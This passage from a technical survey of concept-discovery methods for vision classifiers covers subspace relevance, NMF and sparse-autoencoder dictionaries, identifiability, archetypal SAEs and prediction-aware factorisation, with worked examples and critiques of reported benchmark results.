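If c is θ, this equals the contribution θ·aₖ for orthogonal subspaces. Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to find subspaces with high relevance. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance, which is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Replacing c with a gives PCA without subtracting the mean. PRCA thus leaves out directions that vary a lot but don't affect the output.

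Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole activation space into several orthogonal subspaces. There is no direct formula for finding them, so DRSA improves a random starting point step by step. Its objective favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some images and balances relevance across the subspaces so that it isn't all concentrated in one. With four subspaces, DRSA split VGG16's evidence for "basketball" into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

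Because PRCA maximises relevance, it can report evidence for a class when the original channels contain none. Suppose that the activation is (1, 0) and the context vector is (0, 1), so the one active channel does not affect the class score, which is 0. The direction (1, 1) then has a relevance of ½ and the direction (1, −1) a relevance of −½, and PRCA would choose (1, 1). The two relevance scores still sum to the class score, as Chormai and colleagues prove for any orthogonal division of the space. High relevance in a chosen direction therefore does not prove that the network uses that direction as a unit.

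Unlike Vielhaben and colleagues, they compared their subspaces with random ones. They removed patches from photographs of 50 ImageNet classes, starting with the patches that mattered most to each subspace. The table shows the area under the curve of the class score, where lower is better. All divisions use four subspaces.

| Division | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
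| Found without the network's response | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 |

On VGG16, random subspaces already produced 60 per cent of DRSA's improvement over no division. On the more modern NFNet-F0, random division helped much less, but using the network's response made no difference, so the benefit of searching for relevance varies by network. PRCA's advantage was clearer. On VGG16, a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, where lower is better, compared with 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. The whole activation scored 5.97, and Chormai and colleagues attribute PRCA's improvement over it to removing signals that count against the class.

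Chormai and colleagues' most useful test involved a known flaw in VGG16, which partly recognises cartons by the Chinese watermarks in many of the training photographs. One of DRSA's four subspaces highlighted the watermarks. Its relevance separated images with this problem from others with an AUROC of 0.909 (1 would be perfect), while a method that clusters heat maps reached 0.842. They then added watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of other, similar classes, which lowered the network's accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the subspace's relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points.

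This is better evidence than a sum rule, because the correction reduced the errors that the concept was supposed to cause. The subspace contained legitimate evidence as well as the watermark, so the researchers subtracted only relevance above the average for cartons. Retraining the final layer on watermarked images gained more (4.8 points), but it required creating those images first.

DRSA can also find concepts that several classes share. In a study of six kinds of butterfly, one subspace responded to white dots on both monarchs and admirals, and another to the orange and black pattern found only on monarchs.

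### Segments that people recognise

Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledged that MCD's concepts might confuse non-experts, but did not test this. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* and proposed a new version, HU-MCD, which finds subspaces using image segments instead of grid positions. The segments come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on outlines drawn by people. HU-MCD groups the segments' activations by sparse subspace clustering and then calculates relevance and completeness as MCD does.

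Like ACE, HU-MCD uses segments and must decide what to put around an irregular shape. Grobrügge and colleagues adapted a method that passes a mask through the network along with the image. After each convolution, it keeps values that depend on the visible segment and discards those that depend only on the hidden area. Near the edges, where some filters cover both areas, the original method pads the segment with averages of neighbouring pixels, but this could erase the shape of a small segment such as a tyre. HU-MCD therefore applies the first layer to the unmasked image, which reveals a narrow band around the segment, and starts masking after that. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks the mask so that the background's outline doesn't reveal the object.

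In the user study, 41 people did a matching task modelled on the one for ICE, with five examples from each method. This time they could choose up to three of the five concepts or none. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (%) | 70.2 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| Recognisable concepts (%) | 67.1 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
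| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but could rarely tell them apart. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same one, which suggests that several concepts showed much the same thing. MCD's activation maps also have blurred, blocky edges, while HU-MCD shows clean outlines. Some of HU-MCD's large advantage may therefore come from the display rather than from better subspaces, since SAM's segments would look sensible even if the classifier had learned nothing.

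To test faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues removed and added segments in 500 images, starting with the most relevant concepts. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD when they removed segments, and at least as well as MCD when they added segments to a blank image. In the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, replacing HU-MCD's masking scheme with grey filling made both results worse. Enlarging the grey-filled segments, as ACE does, made little further difference. These comparisons support the masking scheme, but the removal test can't separate the quality of the subspaces from the quality of SAM's outlines, because a segment that follows an object's edge closely removes more of the object for the same number of pixels.

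HU-MCD also needs more concepts than MCD did in its original tests. It found 11 to 20 groups of segments per class, with completeness of 0.65 to 0.79. The number of groups comes from the average number of SAM segments per image, so it reflects how finely SAM divides a photograph, not how many concepts the network has.

*ConceptScope* (2025) objects that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but misses textures, colours and subtypes. The sparse autoencoder in *ConceptScope* separates commercial from military aircraft, and landing from flying. Such omissions are likely when every candidate concept starts as an object outline, though a subspace could still contain the subtypes as different directions. *ConceptScope* also claims that HU-MCD cannot formally measure how a concept relates to a class, but this overlooks HU-MCD's relevance scores.

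Kumar and Ahuja made an outside comparison using SURF, their test of whether the class scores can be calculated from the explanation. With five concepts per class on the Caltech-101 network, the probability error was 0.384 for HU-MCD, 0.426 for MCD and 0.628 for ICE. They attribute the lower errors to the subspaces, which describe more of the network with the same number of concepts. But five subspaces may contain a couple of hundred dimensions, while ICE had only five, so the comparison lets MCD use far more numbers than ICE.

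As Kumar and Ahuja allowed more concepts, both versions of MCD improved steadily, and MCD overtook HU-MCD. They also object that the two methods achieve an exact sum only by including the remainder, which a user cannot interpret. At a completeness of 0.5, half of |θ|² lies in that remainder.

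## 2023 to 2026: one dictionary-learning problem, and whether its answer is unique

Vielhaben and colleagues ordered concept methods by how much freedom each one gives a concept. In the same year, Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the methods by what they allow in the tables U and W. Clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all look for the tables that minimise

‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

and differ only in their constraints. Researchers in signal processing call this problem dictionary learning, and had studied it long before anyone used it to find concepts.

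| Method | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U is one of e₁, …, eᵣ | Each activation gets one unit of one concept |
| PCA | WᵀW = I | Concepts are at right angles and have length 1 |
| NMF | U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0 | Concepts add up and never cancel |
| SAE | U = ψ(A), with ‖u‖₀ ≤ K for each row u | A network ψ computes the coefficients, and at most K of them differ from zero |

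Here eᵢ is a row with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and ‖u‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of u.

The constraints largely determine which method reconstructs activations best. If no activation is negative, no cluster centre is either, so every k-means solution also satisfies NMF's constraints. With the same number of concepts, r, the best NMF solution therefore can't have a larger error than k-means. PCA does at least as well as either, since no other set of r directions gives a smaller squared error.

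An extra constraint can also turn one method into another. Two non-negative columns of U are orthogonal only if no activation has both concepts, so NMF with orthogonal columns in U becomes a form of clustering. (Fel, Boutin and colleagues put this condition on W, which would group the channels instead of the activations.)

### Three networks and ten classes

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF, but not SAEs, on the penultimate layers of ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows:

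| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference between original and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from rebuilt to real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The paper describes the second row as the share of non-zero coefficients, but k-means gives each activation exactly one non-zero coefficient, so its value of 0.95 must be the share of zeros. That would fit a dictionary of 20 concepts.

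On all three networks, the errors follow the order that the constraints imply, so the instability scores are more informative. To measure instability, Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired each concept with its closest counterpart using an optimal one-to-one matching, and measured the angle between the two. Across the three networks, instability was 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA, 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means. They conclude that NMF is the best compromise, as Zhang and colleagues had concluded before them.

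PCA's disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, point out that even unrelated non-negative vectors tend to have a positive cosine similarity. This makes NMF and k-means look more stable, but not PCA, whose directions have mixed signs. Mahner and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the entries of one vector to measure how much agreement chance would produce. The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, so a fair comparison has to ignore it.

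Fel, Boutin and colleagues also object that PCA may miss a concept that is present in every photograph, because it contributes nothing to the variance between them. A dog's head would be such a concept if every photograph of a dog showed it.

### Two crops and too many answers

Finding the best NMF is NP-hard, so solvers may stop at different local optima and return different dictionaries. Even a perfect solver could return different dictionaries if several fit the data equally well.

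The earlier example shows how this can happen. Keep only crops 3 and 4, with activations (2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2). Wheel, (2, 1, 0), and grass, (0, 1, 2), rebuild both exactly, but so do the two activations themselves, because each crop is then one unit of one concept. Infinitely many other pairs also work. The table shows how three of them explain crop 3's score of 11 for the class "lawn mower", with θ = (3, −1, 2):

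| Dictionary | Coefficients of crop 3 | Contributions to the score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 |
| (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) | 0.25 and 1.25 | 2.25 and 8.75 |
| (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 11 |

All three dictionaries leave no residual, preserve every prediction and give contributions that sum to the class score. Their explanations differ completely, but an analyst can't use reconstruction error, prediction fidelity or the sum rule to decide which one to believe.

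Bringing back crops 1 and 2 removes the ambiguity. Crop 1 is pure wheel and has a zero in the last channel. No positive mixture of (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) can produce that zero. With all four crops, wheel and grass are the only pair that fits, although they can be reordered or rescaled.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Donoho and Stodden (2003) with the general result that NMF has a unique answer under assumptions such as separability. The survey describes separability as each concept appearing in at least one sufficiently pure example.

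However, pure examples alone do not always make the factorisation unique. Suppose that wheel were (2, 1, 1) and grass (1, 1, 2), and that the table contained a pure crop of each. NMF could still return (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), which rebuild each pure crop as two thirds of one concept and one third of the other. This cannot happen with the original wheel and grass, because each has a zero in a channel that the other uses, so anything more extreme would need a negative number. This safeguard is probably weaker for CRAFT's pooled activations, since a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position.

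### When a method must find the true concepts

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about other methods. They assume that each image has a vector z of true component values, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, and that its activation is a = Wz, where W is an invertible matrix. A method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to recover z for every image, up to the order and scale of the components.

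They illustrate why this matters with a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so an explanation has to separate the lantern from the darkness to reveal the mistake. But concepts that usually occur together are the hardest to separate.

PCA identifies the components if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in activation space. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent coefficients, doesn't need right angles, but the components must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian. Several independent Gaussian components of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered from it.

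Leemann and colleagues proposed two methods for components that do occur together, based on how they change pixels. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that each component changes different pixels in any given image, as a bird's wings and head do, so it looks for concepts whose gradients fall on separate pixels. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires only that the gradients be at right angles, so two components may affect the same pixels. It also needs the relative sizes of the components' effects to differ between at least two images. Otherwise, one could divide a sky into left and right halves or upper and lower halves, with no basis for choosing between them. Both methods assume that the network is unaffected by any change in the image that the components could not cause.

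When artificial images met the conditions of only one of the two methods, that method recovered the components perfectly and the other failed, as the theory predicts. The results were weaker for a small classifier of coloured shapes. The score below is 1 if each concept matches exactly one component and vice versa.

| Relation between two of the components | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
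| Independent | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Strongly correlated | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

DMA was best when the components were correlated, but it beat ICA only slightly and was far from recovering them fully. Without the correlation, ICA was clearly better. To choose between the methods, an analyst would have to know how the components relate, which is usually unknown.

Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a ResNet-50 trained on images of birds. One concept ran from white birds at one end to black birds at the other. NMF would need two concepts for this, because its coefficients can't be negative. They give no guarantee for NMF, which ICE and CRAFT use, so their conditions don't show when either method finds the true concepts.

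### How many concepts and how many runs

The number of concepts also affects uniqueness. Adding a concept never makes the best possible fit worse, so reconstruction error doesn't show how many to use. With three concepts for the four crops, the third could be any non-negative vector, because its coefficient can be zero for every crop. With too few concepts, NMF has to merge some.

One remedy is to repeat the factorisation and check what recurs. Mahner and colleagues did this for 162 vision networks, using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each network they calculated the similarity between every pair of images as

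exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 for distant ones. They then factorised the table of similarities as S ≈ UUᵀ, with U ≥ 0. The similarities are never negative, so this works even if the activations are. But the result has no dictionary W. It shows how strongly each image has a concept without giving a direction in activation space, so an analyst can't rebuild activations and pass them through h.

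They tried 10, 30, 50, 100 and 200 concepts, with five random starts each. They chose σ to balance explained variance against agreement between runs, and kept the run most like the others. They used 50 concepts for the main analysis and reported that other numbers led to similar conclusions. The median agreement between independent runs on the same network was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The most typical run gives a representative dictionary, but readers also need to know which concepts changed between runs. If two runs have different concepts but nearly the same error, the data probably allow several answers, whereas if one has a clearly larger error, its solver probably stopped too early.

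Mahner and colleagues also measured how often each concept reappeared in other networks. People found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the concepts that recurred least and 4 per cent of those that recurred most. Both groups contributed about equally to reconstructing the similarities, so a concept's contribution is a poor guide to whether it will recur.

### Activations below zero

Activations in many vision transformers can be negative, so plain NMF cannot factorise them. Gildenblat and Hadar set the negative entries to zero, but this discards part of the activation. For example, (2, −1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0).

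Semi-NMF keeps U ≥ 0 but lets W have any sign. A concept still can't be present in a negative amount, but two concepts can now cancel each other out in a channel. Without the constraint W ≥ 0, the four-crop answer is no longer unique. The concepts (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3) also rebuild all four crops in positive amounts, so the method may not find wheel and grass even with pure crops. Convex NMF limits this freedom by making every concept a weighted average of activations.

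Semi-NMF has done well on language models. Shafran and colleagues alternated between an exact formula for W and a multiplicative update for U, and kept only the largest entries of each concept. A language model described each concept from the text that activated it most, then wrote sentences with and without the described content. More than three quarters of the concepts responded more strongly to the sentences with it. Semi-NMF performed about as well as publicly available SAEs and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same text, though Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the small SAEs. The results were similar with 100 to 400 concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that few researchers have compared the methods systematically at a larger scale.

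### One large dictionary for all classes

ICE and CRAFT find a separate small dictionary for each class. An SAE can learn one dictionary with thousands of concepts for all classes, because it trains on small batches with the same tools as other neural networks. It usually computes the coefficients in one step,

u = σ(Va + b),

where V is a table of learned weights, b is a bias and σ sets most entries to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, σ keeps only the K largest. This is faster than NMF, which has to solve a least squares problem for each new activation.

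In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of several vision networks for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. DINOv2, a transformer, produced over 250 million activations per pass, and training took 50 passes. With equally few active concepts, the SAEs reconstructed activations better than semi-NMF and convex NMF, but their dictionaries changed a lot from run to run. For example, the second most important "rabbit" concept from one DINOv2 run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its closest match in another run.

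Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across random seeds, and that frequent, clear features are more stable than rare ones. Choosing the number of concepts is no easier with SAEs than with NMF. As an SAE grows, one feature may split into several. A feature for the word "bank" might split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or into detectors that add nothing.

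### Keeping concepts close to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues tried to stabilise the dictionary by requiring each concept to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Learning a weight for every one of hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the researchers first reduced the data to 32,000 k-means centres c₁, c₂ and so on. In the relaxed version, RA-SAE, concept j is

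wⱼ = p₁ⱼc₁ + p₂ⱼc₂ + … + λⱼ,

where the weights pᵢⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each concept, and λⱼ is a small learned correction. The correction is useful because averaging activations into centres removes the extreme ones, which the concepts may need in order to rebuild the data.

They compared the methods on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, 90 per cent of them inactive for a typical activation. They could not use plain NMF because DINOv2's activations can be negative, so the closest comparison is with the two NMF variants.

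| Method | Variance explained (%) | Stability | Distance of concepts from real activations | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

RA-SAE thus matches an ordinary SAE in reconstruction and the NMF variants in stability. The NMF variants might have done better with their usual update rules, because the researchers instead trained them by gradient descent with a penalty for active concepts.

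Stability is the average cosine between matched concepts from four runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts recur across runs and half are new. It could equally mean that every concept has turned by about 60 degrees. In the first case, but not the second, an analyst could keep the half that recurs.

Coherence normally means the highest cosine between two concepts in the same dictionary. RA-SAE's coherence is 0.97, so at least two of its concepts are almost the same. Barez and colleagues warn that with high coherence, different combinations of concepts can produce the same activation. An image's coefficients can therefore be ambiguous even when the dictionary is stable.

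The explanation for RA-SAE's stability is also open to doubt. In the example with only crops 3 and 4, requiring concepts to be averages of the data gives a unique answer, because only the two activations themselves can rebuild both crops. That answer is wrong, since each concept mixes wheel and grass, but every run would return it. But Fel, Lubana and colleagues standardised their activations, which normally includes subtracting each channel's average. The four crops then become (0, −1, −2), (−2, −1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which surround the origin. Weighted averages of them can point in any direction in their plane, so the constraint limits only a concept's length, and a larger coefficient can make up for a shorter concept.

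The stability may also have another cause. The published pseudocode starts each concept at one of the k-means centres. If all runs share the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary, and the concepts may not move far from it. Starting an ordinary SAE from those centres would show how much the constraint contributes.

### Recovering known objects

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested whether the methods recover known concepts. They made 12 sets of 2,000 collages, each collage showing four objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20 kinds. After factorising a network's pooled activations, they looked for the concept and threshold that best predicted whether each kind of object was present. With DINOv2, average accuracy was as follows:

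| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 76.5 |
| k-means | 76.8 |
| PCA | 79.8 |
| TopK SAE | 81.4 |
| Semi-NMF | 83.0 |
| RA-SAE | 94.5 |

If the four objects in a collage are all different, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the number of kinds of object. The lowest scores may therefore reflect little real detection. RA-SAE leads by a large margin, but the researchers set the number of concepts to the exact number of kinds, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

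A further test compares the dictionary with the network's final layer. For each class, the researchers measured the similarity in direction between the weight vector θ and the closest concept, then averaged over classes. With 32,000 concepts, the best RA-SAE scored 0.62 on a ResNet and 0.56 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.31 and 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE. RA-SAE therefore contains directions that the classifier uses more directly. But a dictionary of the class weights would score a perfect 1 without explaining what any class consists of, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better concepts.

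With 16,000 concepts, RA-SAE also found some in DINOv2 that an analyst might not have thought to look for. One responds to the shadows of dogs, another to the edges of petals, and another to barbers but not to their customers.

### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use human labels to help choose among dictionaries that fit equally well. They start from the set of all activations that a dictionary can build with non-negative coefficients,

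{u₁w₁ + … + uᵣwᵣ : every uᵢ ≥ 0},

and call it the concept cone. NMF and SAEs both define such a cone. Rocchi and colleagues also include PCA in their common formulation and state that all of its methods have non-negative coefficients, but PCA's can be negative, so it defines a whole subspace instead.

Concept bottleneck models can also be described this way. They predict concepts that people have labelled, such as hair colour, then use only those predictions to choose a class. Each labelled concept has a weight vector in activation space. Rocchi and colleagues propose checking whether a few SAE concepts, added in positive amounts, can reproduce these vectors. They don't expect the SAE to match the labels exactly, because it should also find concepts that nobody has labelled. They report that SAEs match the labelled concepts best at intermediate sparsity and dictionary size.

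In the crop example, if people have supplied the direction of wheel, (2, 1, 0), this check rules out the dictionary made of crops 3 and 4, because wheel lies outside their cone. It does not rule out the dictionary made of (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3), whose wider cone includes wheel. If a dictionary has enough concepts pointing in all directions, its cone contains every vector, so containment proves nothing. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how few concepts are needed and how well the directions and coefficients agree, and they argue that no single measure is sufficient.

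A more basic difficulty is that a concept bottleneck model's vectors detect concepts, while the columns of W rebuild activations. A network could detect wheel without reacting to grass by using (1, 0, 0), because grass has nothing in the first channel. This vector measures the amount of wheel perfectly in every mixture of the two, but it is not a positive combination of wheel and grass, so the correct dictionary would fail the containment test.

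## Tying the factors to the network's predictions and to words

NMF minimises the error in the activations, regardless of how that error affects the output. Even a small residual can account for much of the class score, as in the example used for ICE. Some researchers have therefore used the network's predictions in the search for concepts, and more recently others have fixed the concepts' names before the search begins. A third group builds new classifiers that compute with concepts, instead of explaining an existing network.

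### Concepts that preserve accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, look for concepts that carry enough information to classify images. They take the dot product of each concept with the activation at every grid position and set low values to zero. A small neural network, trained for the purpose, converts the results back into activations for h. The concepts are complete if the resulting predictions are as accurate as the original ones:

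completeness = (accuracy with concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, the original network 90 per cent and the concepts alone 70 per cent, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. (MCD's later score, also called completeness, uses only the final layer's weights.) Training adjusts the concepts so that predictions made from them are accurate. Two further terms in the training objective keep the concepts readable by pulling each one towards the activations of its closest image regions and pushing different concepts apart.

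ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. A concept's share is the completeness it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the concepts could join. Suppose wheel alone gives a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.5, and both together 0.9. Wheel adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. Grass gets 0.4, and the two shares add up to 0.9.

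High completeness does not prove that the original network uses the concepts, because the small network in the middle can learn different rules. If every photograph of a lawn mower contains grass, the small network can predict "lawn mower" from grass alone, even if the original network relies only on the wheels.

### A penalty for changed predictions

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, keeps NMF and adds a penalty. It minimises

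½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p‖q), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where p holds the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations and q those from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, and large if q gives little probability to a class that p favours. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with the activation error.

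For the fifth crop in the first example, the network gives bicycle a probability of 99.8 per cent from the activation (3, 5, 1) but only 0.7 per cent from the rebuilt (4, 3, 2), so the divergence is about 5. Wheel and grass both score higher for lawn mower than for bicycle, so no positive amounts of them can restore the bicycle label. The penalty would have to make FACE change the dictionary, for example by giving wheel more of the middle channel. This would improve the prediction, but the wheel concept might then match pictures of wheels less well.

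Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates don't work here because the penalty depends on h. Bhusal and colleagues instead use projected gradient descent, which changes U and W slightly to reduce the objective, then sets any negative entries to zero. They initialise both matrices with NNDSVD, which builds non-negative factors from the main directions of the data. The layers before the factorisation stay frozen, so a class with 1,500 images takes about half a minute. They prove that small enough steps never increase the objective and lead to a stationary point. The proof covers plain gradient steps, but their implementation uses Adam, which rescales every step.

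They also offer a guarantee for the predictions. By Pinsker's inequality,

Σ|p − q| ≤ √(2·KL(p‖q)),

where a sum of 2 would mean complete disagreement. The inequality holds for any factorisation, including ICE's, so the guarantee is only as good as the divergence that a method reaches. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, FACE's average divergence was 0.302, which allows a sum of 0.78. The actual average was 0.53, so about a quarter of the probability moved to different classes.

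### What the weight does

The same test varied λ over 45 orders of magnitude:

| Weight λ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ | 0.302 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.476 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 |

At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is too small to affect the calculation, so the first row is effectively ordinary NMF with FACE's starting point and optimiser. The divergence is the same at 10⁻⁵, the value Bhusal and colleagues use for ImageNet and COCO elsewhere in the paper. This suggests that something other than the penalty produced most of FACE's advantage there.

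The starting point is an obvious possible cause of the gap. For the class "golf", starting from NNDSVD gave a divergence of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92, while random starting tables gave 1.49 and 0.39. Running CRAFT from the same starting point would show how much of the gap remains.

However, when Bhusal and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with the squared difference in class scores, the ImageNet deletion score fell from 0.89 to 0.82, which suggests that the penalty has some effect. They also report a divergence of 0.220 for FACE in their main results, with the same network and dataset, and do not explain why it differs from 0.302.

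The rise in divergence at larger weights is also strange. A heavier penalty could never increase the divergence if the optimiser always found the best solution, so it must be stopping at a worse one. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching probabilities for 1,000 classes at once, and found that they could use a weight of 10⁵ on CelebA, which has only four classes.

### Better scores, and why

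Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods on 10 classes from ImageNet, 5 from COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and 4 from CelebA, with 25 concepts per class. Their results for ResNet-34 follow, with higher scores being better for insertion and deletion.

| Dataset | Method | Activation error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
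| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

ICE always has the smallest activation error but never the smallest divergence, which supports the criticism that a small activation error does not ensure a small divergence. FACE does best on every other measure, including on MobileNetV2.

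The KL column, however, measures the very quantity that FACE minimises, apparently on the images used for the fitting. The deletion score is not independent of it either. With r concepts, the score is

(1/(r + 1)) × Σ(accuracy before any deletion − accuracy after k deletions),

summed over k from 1 to r. "Before any deletion" refers to the rebuilt activations. CRAFT kept only 40 per cent of the labels for the class "train", so its deletion score there could not exceed 0.38, however well it ranked its concepts. Part of what deletion rewards is therefore agreement between the original and rebuilt predictions.

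The scores also favour dictionaries in which a single concept is enough to restore the label. If a blank activation gives the wrong label and the first concept alone restores the right one, the insertion score with 25 concepts is 0.98, the highest possible. FACE scores 0.97 on all three datasets, so one concept must usually be enough. Bhusal and colleagues also calculate a Gini index, which measures how unequally importance is spread over the concepts. It would be 0.96 if a single concept had all the importance, and FACE's values run from 0.90 to 0.95. Sobol indices exaggerate such inequality, but importance is still clearly concentrated in very few concepts.

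Bhusal and colleagues count this as an advantage because a short explanation is easier to read. But a single concept that means "whatever makes this a church" would do just as well without explaining anything. Vielhaben and colleagues had discounted the steep deletion curves of PCA and orthogonal MCD for the same reason.

### Matching the output is not using the concept

Bhusal and colleagues argue that the predictions help to single out the right concepts among many possible ones. The predictions can do this only to a limited extent, because the whole objective depends on U and W through their product, UWᵀ. Two dictionaries that rebuild the same activations therefore get the same penalty. The three dictionaries that fitted crops 3 and 4 perfectly, and split the lawn mower score in completely different ways, would all have a penalty of zero.

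For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT's main concept is hair, ICE's is the forehead and FACE's is facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face, and warn against trusting an explanation because it looks sensible. The warning is fair, but their conclusion assumes that FACE is right. Changing the hair colour in the photographs, and then the face, would test that conclusion directly. Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether people understand FACE's concepts, and acknowledge that the penalty might make the concepts harder to interpret.

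### Starting from the names

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, object that FACE's concepts still arrive without names. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), reverses the usual order. It fixes the coefficients in advance with the help of language and learns only the dictionary:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove the class name and near-duplicates.
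2. For each position on the grid, LAD draws a small red circle at that spot in the photograph. CLIP then measures how well the marked photograph matches each phrase.
3. These similarities form the table U. LAD finds the W ≥ 0 that minimises ½‖A − UWᵀ‖².
4. For a new image, LAD drops CLIP's maps and solves for the coefficients by non-negative least squares, as ICE does.

With U fixed, the third step is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The solution may still not be unique. If CLIP produces the same map for "metal strings" and "fret markers", the data determine only the sum of their two dictionary columns, and any non-negative split of that sum fits equally well.

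Because of the fourth step, the heat map for "pointy ears" in a new photograph shows where the learned direction is present, rather than where CLIP detects pointy ears. The name is accurate only if the direction represents pointy ears and little else.

### Features without a name

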